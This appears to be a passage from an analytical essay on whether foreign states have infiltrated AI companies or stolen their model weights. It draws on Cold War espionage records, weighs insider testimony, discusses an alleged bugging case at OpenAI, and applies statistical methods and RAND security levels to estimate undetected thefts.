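The proof came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the stolen material. In 1981 he began working for French intelligence, which called him Farewell. As Weiss recounts, Vetrov supplied 4,000 documents, the names of more than 200 Line X officers and over 100 leads to their recruits. In the documents, the KGB assessed that Line X had met between two thirds and three quarters of its requirements. The KGB had a reason to claim success because it was reporting to the ministries it served. Line X could also have met some requirements from open publications or legal purchases.

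Weiss says Vetrov volunteered for ideological reasons, while other accounts stress his resentment at being passed over for promotion. Oleson (2024) adds in *Farewell Dossier* that a French contact, Prévost, had once helped him hide an embarrassing incident from Soviet officials in Paris. President Mitterrand later suspected that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would share the documents. A defector's motive matters mainly as a clue to whether the documents are genuine. Western governments used Vetrov's to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and sources, and the KGB would hardly have accepted that loss to spread a hoax.

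The US government did not announce what it had learned. Weiss proposed using the KGB's shopping list to supply the agency with products that would later fail. The plan worked best if Moscow thought its collection was still secret.

### The Stasi's industrial reports

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, destroyed most of its files in 1989 and 1990. A surviving database records what each informant supplied and when. Two economists used the database to analyse almost 200,000 reports from 1970 to 1989, according to Robotics and Automation News' *The effect of industrial espionage on economic growth*.

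In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the flow of reports with each industry's productivity, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated that without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information.

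The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the damage. It also doesn't show how many thefts or spies there were, since one informant could file hundreds of reports. To find out what share of this espionage West Germany had noticed, a researcher would have to match the informants in the database to West German investigations.

### What the ratios show

Another defector, the KGB officer Yuri Nosenko, went over to the Americans in 1964 and named hundreds of colleagues. A declassified paper published by The Black Vault compares his names with what Western agencies already had.

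| Group | Known | Total in the later record | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources on the atomic bomb project, known to the public in 1951 | 2 | 5 to 7 | 29–40% |
| Contacts in Venona whom investigators ever identified | Fewer than 175 | 349 | Under 50% |
| Contacts in Venona who were prosecuted | Probably fewer than 20 | 349 | Under 6% |
| KGB officers stationed abroad, known or suspected before Nosenko | 41 | 51 | 80% |
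| Staff of the KGB's domestic counterintelligence branch, known before Nosenko | 47 | 435 | 11% |

The shares range from under 6 percent to 80 percent, largely because "known" means different things. Hall was known to the FBI but not to the public. The Nosenko figures also count intelligence officers rather than the people who stole secrets for them. Western agencies could watch Soviet embassies, where many of the officers abroad worked, but had little access to an office in Moscow.

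Even the 80 percent figure is uncertain. The CIA held Nosenko prisoner for more than three years because some officers thought Moscow had sent him, though the agency eventually accepted him as genuine. If he had been a plant, the KGB would have told him to name officers the Americans already knew about, making the known share look higher than it was.

None of these ratios can be used to estimate total AI thefts from the known cases. Seven atomic spies are too few to give a reliable rate, and the larger totals are counts of contacts and officers whose jobs varied widely.

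### How far the comparison with AI holds

Wartime America was an unusually easy target for Soviet spies. Benson and Warner point out that the Soviet Union was an ally and could post large numbers of officials there, many of whom Americans welcomed. The FBI's director allegedly did not know about the atomic bomb project until 1943, when agents heard of it while watching a Communist Party official. No American agency now regards China as an ally, but AI companies are not obviously harder to steal from than Los Alamos was. Los Alamos had fences and military guards, while AI companies' staff carry networked laptops and can leave for a competitor.

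Ideology also gave Moscow a supply of willing helpers. The American Communist Party had 50,000 to 75,000 members before the war, and party officials helped to find and vet recruits. China has no comparable organisation in AI companies. But money can also motivate a source, as it did Jones Orin York, a KGB source in the aircraft industry who was not a party member, and an outside hacker doesn't need a recruit. Line X, which pursued commercial technology decades after the height of American communism, is a better precedent for AI espionage than the wartime networks.

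Wartime spies photographed paper documents. One agent in Washington gave the KGB 56 rolls of film, which a courier took to Moscow, and the government offices he took the documents from had no automatic record of the copying. An AI company's servers can record copying, so the company has a better chance of noticing the theft of model weights, though not of a training method that an engineer has memorized. Thefts could also come to light later in different ways. Modern encryption is unlikely to fail because of duplicated key pages, as the Soviet messages in Venona did, but a single leak can expose a contractor's files within a few years, as happened to i-Soon.

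The choice of examples exaggerates the undercount. Mitrokhin worked in a foreign intelligence archive and Vetrov in an office that evaluated stolen technology, so both had plenty to reveal. Historians would have written far less about a defector from a service that had stolen nothing. Venona is a partial exception, because the Army started work on the telegrams without knowing that they concerned espionage, but the project became famous for what the telegrams contained.

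The Cold War records show that a state can run a large espionage campaign against advanced technology while officials deny it exists, and that the public can underestimate it for decades. Line X operated for eleven years before Western governments had documents to prove it. Hall gave the Soviets bomb secrets in 1944, and the public learned his name about half a century later. If a theft of model weights in 2023 stayed hidden for as long, it would come to light in the 2070s. However, the Cold War records can't show that AI companies have lost secrets to undiscovered spies.

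## Weighing claims that AI companies are already penetrated

Historians of Soviet espionage eventually got the KGB's own notes. Nobody outside has such records for AI, so people who think spies are already inside the AI companies rely heavily on what insiders say. Their claims often merge four propositions that need different evidence:

1. Foreign states are targeting the companies.
2. The companies' defences are too weak to keep a capable state out.
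3. Somebody inside is working for a state.
4. A state has taken important secrets.

A company can be a target with weak defences and still employ no spies. A spy in the sales department may never gain access to a model, and hackers can copy a model without help from an insider.

### Aschenbrenner and Gladstone

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. He wrote that the leading AI companies were "handing the key secrets for AGI to the CCP on a silver platter". AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party. As a former employee who knew about the 2023 break-in at OpenAI's employee forum, Aschenbrenner is a good witness on weak security, but he did not show that China had received anything.

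Harris and Harris (2025) went further in *America's Superintelligence Project*: "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated." The two brothers work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers. A footnote to the sentence says that other powers have probably penetrated the companies too and explains why China is the most serious competitor, but it contains no evidence.

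On the US intelligence scale, "almost certain" means at least 95 percent. The Harrises don't have to follow that scale, but their claim is even stronger because it covers all the companies. If there were five companies and their chances of having been penetrated were independent, each chance would have to be about 99 percent for the chance of all five to reach 95 percent. The chances are probably not independent, since a service that can get into one company can try the same methods on the others, so the chance needed for each company is somewhat lower.

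The evidence elsewhere in the document is mostly testimony. The Harrises report that during an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, insiders told them that leading models' weights were being "regularly stolen by nation-state actors". If true, this would establish the fourth proposition. But the redacted public version gives no company, model, date or culprit for these thefts.

The people quoted directly are less certain. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", since spies were probably seeing all of its work. A former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit spoke of how compromised one company "might be". A former OpenAI researcher thought its leaders knew that the CCP had "probably" penetrated them, but admitted to guessing at their thinking. Several tentative accounts can justify a confident conclusion if each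 rests on different evidence, but these people may all have been repeating the same suspicion.

In another footnote, Harris and Harris wrote that later events had justified the insiders' concerns, and gave examples.

- Chinese hackers had targeted OpenAI's employees. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, reports that the group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer support emails to staff. This shows that OpenAI was a target.
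- A former Google engineer had stolen AI secrets and "siphoned them to Chinese firms". This was Linwei Ding, whose prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files.
- Chinese state-backed hackers had obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft. They used it to read email, including US officials' messages, which doesn't show that they took an AI model.

The Harrises gave TIME further details, which Perrigo reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They said a former OpenAI researcher had told them of two flaws through which a state could steal model weights. One had been reported on OpenAI's internal Slack channels and had stayed unfixed for months. The brothers had also heard from national security officials and data centre operators about an attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual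 property. They did not say whose property it was or who took it.

OpenAI replied that it was not clear what the claims referred to and that they "appear outdated". The reply concerns its security practices and leaves open whether a spy had ever got in. Greg Allen of CSIS also argued about vulnerability, telling Perrigo that criminal gangs had hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than those gangs.

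### Coxon's 90 percent

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a widely reported warning about the dangers of AI. On 7 October, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that he was 90 percent sure there were Chinese spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Malayalam-language story (Mathrubhumi, 2026) also summarises his view that China can steal technology from American AI companies. That ability is a reason to expect spies at these companies, but it is not evidence that any particular person is one.

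In *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Pearl (2026) reports Coxon's statement that he left Anthropic before his shares vested and so would not profit if his warnings raised its value. That matters for his claims about how powerful AI will become, but saying that Anthropic employs spies would be more likely to lower its value. For that claim, having no shares mainly removes a reason to keep quiet. He could still benefit from the attention. Working at Anthropic would have taught him little about who works for OpenAI.

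### The recording device at OpenAI

Six days after the Mathrubhumi story, US officials announced that the FBI had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, for bugging a conference room. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi, had joined OpenAI in July 2025. The original source is a criminal complaint, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives discussed unpublished research and strategy. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted.

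*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) gives more of the evidence. The FBI says that Alfozan used his spouse's chatbot account to ask how to build and install a recorder and encrypt the audio. On 5 October, after OpenAI had removed the device, he allegedly returned and looked behind the television. A bag containing his identification also held a similar recorder. OpenAI called the device it had found sophisticated, but the recorder in the FBI's photograph carries the brand of Seeed Studio, which sells electronics to hobbyists. A trained agent would also have had less need to ask a chatbot for help. Neither point rules out a state, because intelligence services also use amateurs.

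The complaint does not explain why Alfozan wanted the recordings, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Alfozan is charged with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, an offense that requires neither a foreign link nor a stolen trade secret.

Prosecutors cited Alfozan's Saudi connections when arguing that he might flee. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) relays WIRED's report that a member of the Saudi royal family exchanged WhatsApp messages with him throughout 2025 and 2026 and was allegedly recruiting him for a Saudi AI project. In May the royal wrote that "Saudi needs you" more than the US did, and Alfozan allegedly agreed. The Saudi consulate later offered to help fund his bail. These contacts make a Saudi buyer more plausible. But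 the recruitment doesn't show that anyone asked him to bug the room, and a consulate may help an arrested citizen who has never worked for it.

On 19 October, a judge kept Alfozan in jail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

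News outlets gave different reasons for the release. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* said the judge had cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), following CNBC, said the judge saw no imminent flight risk, the usual question at a bail hearing. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that prosecutors then asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail, and that a hearing was set for 3 December.

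| Statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Somebody hid a recorder in the executives' room | OpenAI and the FBI both say so |
| Alfozan planted it | Alleged, and he has pleaded not guilty |
| Recordings or other secrets left OpenAI | OpenAI and the FBI had found no evidence of this by 13 October |
| A government asked for the recordings | Not charged, and no public evidence |
| The case involves China | Nobody has alleged this |

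OpenAI also said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It did not mention conversations, which a recorder would capture. Despite the timing, the case does little to confirm Coxon's claim about Chinese spies. It does show that an employee could get a recorder into one of OpenAI's most sensitive rooms and that a security sweep could find it.

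### What each piece of evidence supports

The companies' own statements mostly concern the first proposition. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes Anthropic telling investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it. Some of them may have wanted only a salary, as many North Korean remote workers do. Constantin also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence to watch for threats among its staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors insider risk. A company might take these precautions whether it had found a spy or only feared one.

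| Evidence | Targeted? | Vulnerable? | State agent inside? | Important secrets taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner on OpenAI's security | Assumed | Yes, firsthand | No evidence | The 2023 break-in, with no known state link |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| The two flaws described to Gladstone | No evidence | Yes, relayed | No evidence | No evidence |
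| Gladstone's insiders on stolen weights | Yes, relayed | Yes, relayed | Not necessarily | Yes, relayed and without details |
| Coxon's 90 percent | Assumed | Claimed | An estimate | No evidence |
| False applicants at Anthropic | Yes, though perhaps for wages | No evidence | Attempts only | No evidence |
| The recorder at OpenAI | Possibly | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* describes the December 2026 security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. These assessments are further evidence that the companies are vulnerable.

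### How far testimony should move a sceptic

Testimony is worth most when the speaker saw the evidence personally and can give details. The researcher who described an open flaw on Slack made a claim that OpenAI could check against its own messages. The claim "CCP-penetrated" is much harder to test, because if an audit finds no spy, a believer can reply that a good spy would have passed it. A claim that a particular company lost a particular model in March 2024 could be proved false, for example if the model did not exist until June.

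Agreement among the witnesses is also stronger evidence if they learned what they know separately. Harris and Harris discuss Aschenbrenner's memo and essay, and both the essay and the Gladstone document were public long before Coxon spoke. The later accounts may therefore add little to the first.

A source's motives can make a claim more or less credible. Gladstone advises on AI security, so it may gain work if officials are alarmed, and Aschenbrenner had a dispute with the company he criticised. But an employee who tells an outsider that their own company is insecure risks their job for no obvious reward. The companies have an incentive to reassure customers and investors, so their denials need the same scrutiny.

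Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain AI company employs a foreign agent. A former employee then says that it surely does. The sceptic should raise the estimate less if the employee would be likely to say this even if there were no agent.

| Chance of the statement if there is an agent | Chance of the statement if there is none | Sceptic's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
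| 80% | 8% | 53% |
| 80% | 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |

In the first row, the odds of an agent start at 1 to 9. The statement is ten times as likely if there is an agent as if there isn't, so the odds become 10 to 9. In the second row, employees make such statements almost as often when there is no agent, so the statement barely changes the estimate.

The second row is probably closer to the truth for most researchers. A competent agent looks like any other colleague, so whether coworkers suspect espionage depends on other things, such as careless security or a running joke. The first row might fit a member of the security team who had seen the investigation file, but those people are usually the least free to talk.

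With the second row's figures, the estimate rises to 32 percent if five employees make the statement and the sceptic treats each account as independent, but it should stay near 13 percent if all five are repeating one rumour.

### The argument from base rates

Some people would say testimony is unnecessary. States have placed or recruited insiders at many organisations with less valuable secrets, so it would be surprising if they had failed at every AI company. In 2022, for instance, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as a Saudi agent. He had passed on information about users who criticised the kingdom. Several Soviet spies also worked at Los Alamos, despite its fences and guards.

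The argument is good enough to make a confident denial unreasonable. The probability it supports depends on the share of employees who work for a foreign state, which nobody knows. If two companies have 5,000 employees each and one employee in 1,700 works for a foreign state, the chance that both companies have at least one agent is about 90 percent, which is Coxon's figure. If the rate is one in 17,000, the chance is about 6 percent. Neither rate would seem absurd to someone who knew only the famous cases.

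Famous cases are also a poor way to estimate the rate, because they leave out the companies that no spy ever joined. A proper base rate needs companies with and without spies, observed over the same number of years. But a rate based on known cases could also be too low, because many infiltrations stay hidden and AI companies are more attractive targets than the average employer. In any event, the argument supports only the third proposition. Abouammo's job gave him access to users' details, but an agent in an AI company's marketing team might have no way to reach the weights.

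### Suspicion by nationality

Estimates of how many spies there are can quickly turn into suspicion of particular colleagues. Harris and Harris called insider threats "a big problem" partly because a large fraction of the researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and added that the CCP also uses US citizens with ties to China. Two days after Alfozan's arrest was announced, *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026) turned the case of one Saudi engineer into a question about foreign employees in general.

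Nationality is a very poor test of who is a spy, although the concern about foreign ties has some basis. Xu Yanjun looked for engineers with connections to China, and a government can threaten relatives who still live there. But suppose a company has 2,000 foreign employees, two of whom are agents, and a screening method that flags 90 percent of agents and 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent people and fewer than two agents on average. Those innocent people might lose promotions, access to their own projects or their jobs. A manager who trusts employees because they are citizens could also miss a spy. Theodore Hall, David Greenglass, George Koval and Oscar Seborer, four of the Soviet sources on the atomic bomb project, were all born in the United States.

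Fear of discrimination can also discourage people from discussing a real threat. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that someone in OpenAI's personnel department had called worrying about Chinese espionage racist. A company can avoid some of this conflict by restricting everyone's access to weights and investigating what people do. OpenAI's security team found the recorder by sweeping a room, a method that would have worked no matter who had planted it. Companies also need help from the employees whom foreign services are most likely to approach. The best public evidence against a Chinese intelligence officer exists because an engineer whom Xu had cultivated agreed to help the FBI. Engineers who expect their employer to treat them as suspects have less reason to report such an approach.

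## Estimating what has not been detected

Jacob Coxon's 90 percent figure depends on a rate of infiltration that nobody has measured. Statisticians have methods for estimating quantities that can't be counted directly, such as the number of fish in a lake, and some of these methods fit espionage at least roughly. But each method requires a number that outsiders don't have, so the estimate depends heavily on what they assume instead.

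### Intruders who are still inside

If intrusions begin at a steady rate, the average number in progress at any moment is

L = λ × W

where λ (lambda) is the number that begin each year and W is their average length in years. If four intrusions a year begin at AI companies and last 400 days on average, about 4.4 are in progress on a typical day (4 × 400 ÷ 365).

The best public figures for W come from the security firm Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. In the cases behind its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to its discovery, was 14 days overall but 122 days in the espionage cases. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes hackers with suspected links to China who had hidden in the networks of American law firms, technology companies and others for 393 days on average. They used a backdoor called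 Brickstorm, a program that lets an intruder return at will.

With four intrusions a year, these three figures give 0.15, 1.3 and 4.3 intrusions in progress. The first two estimates are too low even for the cases Mandiant saw, because they use medians. The formula needs the mean, which a few very long intrusions raise well above the median. The 14-day figure is also a poor guide to espionage because it includes intrusions by criminals who want the victim to know. Attackers notified the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases.

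All of these averages leave out the intrusions that nobody found. In a hypothetical example, ten intrusions begin each year. Victims find six of them after an average of 200 days, and in the other four the intruder leaves unnoticed after 1,000 days. An investigator who sees only the six would calculate that an average of 3.3 intrusions are in progress at any given time. Across all ten, the average length is 520 days and the average number in progress is 14.2, more than four times the investigator's figure. The investigator's figure is too low because leaving out the undetected cases lowers both the number of intrusions per year and their average length.

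Recent intrusions also distort the average. An intrusion that began in January 2025 could count for nine months at most in the average Mandiant published that September, however long the intruder eventually stayed.

The Brickstorm investigations show how an intrusion can be missing from the data. Investigators often could not tell how the hackers had got in, because the victim's logs no longer went back that far. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. The hackers favoured network appliances, such as the devices that connect remote staff to an office, which have little storage and cannot run ordinary security software (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In several cases the hackers had already removed Brickstorm and investigators found it only in old backups, so a victim without those backups might have found nothing.

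Finding one victim did not necessarily lead investigators to the next, because Yoder and colleagues never saw the hackers reuse a control domain or a copy of the malware. Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google warns that China-linked malware will haunt networks for years*.

The arrival rate, the other half of the formula, is even harder to find. One of the few public figures from the attackers' side is in RAND's report on model weights, which cites a newspaper account that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If a rival state ran as many today and aimed 2 percent of them at AI companies, that would be four or five a year. The 2 percent is a guess, and at 0.2 percent there would be about one every two years.

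Even a correct estimate would count intruders, not thefts. An intruder can spend a year in a company's email system without getting near a model, or copy a research document on the first day. In several Brickstorm cases, hackers logged in to the victims' internal code stores and downloaded whole collections of code. At an AI company, that could be a serious loss of algorithmic insights even if the model weights were safe.

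### Comparing two lists

Biologists who want to count the fish in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see how many carry a mark. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two lists of cases. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases and have m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For example, one list might contain 40 thefts from court records and another 30 from security firms, with 12 thefts on both. The first list contains 12 of the second's 30 thefts, or 40 percent. If it also contains 40 percent of all thefts, the total is 100. The two lists together contain 58 different thefts, so 42 would be missing from both.

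The calculation works only if a theft's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Compilers often violate this assumption by copying from each other. If the second compiler adds ten cases from the first list, the second list grows to 40 and the overlap to 22, and the estimated total falls from 100 to 73. The record then looks more complete, although nobody has found another theft. CFR's tracker has this problem because it started from other lists.

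Lists that specialise in different kinds of theft produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose there were 50 insider thefts and 50 hacks. Court records include half of the insider thefts and a tenth of the hacks, while security firms' lists include half of the hacks and a tenth of the insider thefts. Each list then has 30 cases, and five appear on both, so the formula gives 30 × 30 ÷ 5 = 180 thefts when there were 100.

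Matching the cases is also difficult, because security firms usually leave out the victim's name. If the compilers in the first example recognised only eight of the 12 shared cases, they would estimate 150 thefts instead of 100. A single match changes the estimate even more with the very short lists that exist for AI. Lists of four and three thefts give an estimated total of six if they share two cases, and 12 if they share one.

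More fundamentally, the method can only estimate thefts that had some chance of getting onto both lists. If a state has also carried out 100 thefts that no victim, prosecutor or security firm could have noticed, the estimate in the first example is still 100, but the true total is 200. Adding a third or fourth list can help reveal copying and specialisation, but not thefts that none of the lists could include. A defector's files might reveal those thefts, because the thieves' own records don't depend on the victim noticing anything.

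### When the count is zero

For state thefts of a frontier model's weights, both lists would be empty, so the formula would give zero times zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Medical researchers have a rule for a similar problem, a drug trial in which no patient suffers a particular side effect.

Applying it to AI requires that the count really be zero, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. The most obvious possible exceptions are the two leaks that RAND cites, of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to selected outsiders, somebody with access apparently passed them on, and nobody has blamed a state. The other known thefts were of material other than weights, such as the chip files that Linwei Ding took from Google. The contractors who misused Claude Mythos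 Preview in April 2026 took no weights, according to The Next Web. Gladstone's insiders said that states regularly stole weights, but the public version of their claim identifies no case.

One company over one year makes one company-year. If thefts happen independently at an average rate of r per company per year, the chance of none in k company-years is e^(−rk). That chance falls to 5 percent when rk is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is

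r ≤ 3 ÷ k

Ten companies over three years make 30 company-years, and dividing 3 by 30 gives a bound of 0.1 thefts per company per year. If the true rate were higher than that, a record with no thefts would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 0.1 also depends on what one believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent. Counting one of the two leaks as a theft would raise the 3 in this calculation to about 4.7, and counting both would raise it to about 6.3.

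So far the calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If only a share q does, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (k × q).

| Share of thefts that become public (q) | Upper bound per company per year | Thefts over 30 company-years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 | 30 |
| 3% | 3.3 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 300 |

The last column gives the largest expected number of thefts that is still compatible with the absence of public reports at this level of confidence. It is not an estimate of how many thefts have happened, and zero thefts would fit every row equally well. If q is 10 percent, each company's weights are probably not being stolen five times a year, but they could be stolen once every two years.

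Delays weaken the bound further, because a theft from last month has had little time to come out. If thefts take 393 days on average to come out, with many short delays and a few very long ones, the 30 company-years count as only about 20, and the first bound in the table rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The companies' risks may also be linked. If one flaw at a shared supplier would expose all ten companies, three years without a known theft are closer to three observations than to 30, and the upper bound is one such campaign a year.

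Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. If "vast majority" means at least nine in ten, q is no higher than 10 percent for such attacks. It could be lower, since the experts could not count attacks they didn't know about. But they were describing attacks on all kinds of targets, and an official may know about many attacks because their own government carried them out. Those attacks would be weak evidence of how often a theft from a Californian company becomes public.

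### Asking experts

RAND consulted 32 experts for its 2024 study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, the researchers sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", based on the resources available to an operation.

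| Capacity | Typical attacker | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

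Security levels use the same numbers. A company at level 3 can protect its weights from attackers of capacity 3 and below, but not reliably from a state agency.

The experts scored 38 methods of attack from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each kind of attacker. The researchers showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are the researchers' judgment of where opinion centred rather than a calculated average.

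Each score estimates how likely one operation is to succeed with one method, which may be only one step towards the weights. The hypothetical victim is an average technology company with basic security, not OpenAI or Google. The scores also don't measure how often anyone tries. They are therefore not probabilities that somebody has stolen a model.

The experts agreed more about attackers of capacity 1 to 3 than about states, which matter most here. RAND discarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not use a method they had already used. This is sensible, but it mostly corrects underestimates of what attackers can do, because the absence of known attacks cannot prove that a method is infeasible.

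A later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined a separate set of five security levels for algorithmic insights. A company can be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, because securing the few servers that hold the weights does not stop an engineer from revealing the insights. Any security level given for a company therefore needs to specify which asset it covers.

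### The assessments of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale for model weight security (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully" at level 3. The online essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier AI companies at roughly level 3.

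Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters, which could not independently verify the story.

Anthropic's objection matters, because an outside assessor can miss defences that a company keeps secret. But an assessor can also miss weaknesses, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too low. Anthropic had also already conceded the main point. Faisal reports that in August the company described sophisticated insiders, and nation-state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could meet that standard. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own security, although saying that everyone shares it makes the admission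 less damaging.

According to Mehta, Rosen also said the companies might stay at this level because the measures needed for better protection could all slow the development of new models. She said the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see.

In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had already broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws, according to Rao (*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). The break-in was therefore not a theft, and getting into one part of a company does not necessarily give access to its model weights.

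The Hacktron case raises a question about RAND's scale, which dates from 2024 and measures attackers partly by their number and budget. Three people with a capable AI model may now be able to do work that once took ten professionals. If so, a company that met level 3 in 2024 and has not changed its security since may no longer keep out a criminal gang, let alone a state.

### From vulnerability to theft

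A weak defence raises the chance that an attack will succeed, but somebody still has to attack. If each attempt has a chance p of success and there are a independent attempts, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)^a

If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is 20 percent after one attempt, 67 percent after five and 89 percent after ten. With no attempts it is zero, however weak the defences are. The assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds (p), but estimating the number of attempts (a) requires other evidence, such as the phishing emails that a China-linked group sent to OpenAI's staff. Most of the attempts that outsiders know about failed.

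States have strong reasons to want frontier weights, so *a* is unlikely to be zero. But they may have easier ways to get what they need, such as distillation, hiring or downloading open models. They may also save their best methods for a more valuable model next year. These choices make it hard to estimate the probability of theft from a security level, and neither the RAND studies nor the published accounts of the December assessments give such an estimate.

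A company could measure its own detection rate by staging thefts, because it would know the total number, which is unknown for real thefts. If a hired team copied dummy weights 20 times and the security staff noticed 14 of the thefts, the detection rate would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 percent. The result would apply only to attackers like the hired team, and a foreign intelligence service may be more skilled, more patient or have agents on the security staff. Published results from several companies would still be a much better basis for q than the guesses in the table above, although q would have to be lower than the measured rate because some detected thefts are never made public.

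### Whether forecasts can be checked

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were well calibrated but tended to be too cautious. But the researchers could score these forecasts only because someone had been able to find out what happened.

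Nobody can score a judgment about hidden theft in the same way. Coxon's 90 percent will remain unchecked unless a spy is caught or files that would name any spies become public and name none. RAND's scores also run from 1 to 5 and have no exact meaning as percentages. Experts with a good record on public events, such as elections or wars, may have no special skill at judging secret ones, and those who specialize in secret events may have had little feedback on their judgments.

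Forecasting sites and surveys can avoid this problem by asking about something observable, such as whether a credible news outlet will report a state theft of frontier weights before 2028, but that changes the question. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of one theft by then, and a 10 percent chance that any theft would be reported in time, should answer 5 percent. If no report appears, the forecaster will get an excellent score whether or not the theft took place. Anyone who quotes the 5 percent as the chance of a theft would understate the forecaster's estimate by a factor of ten.
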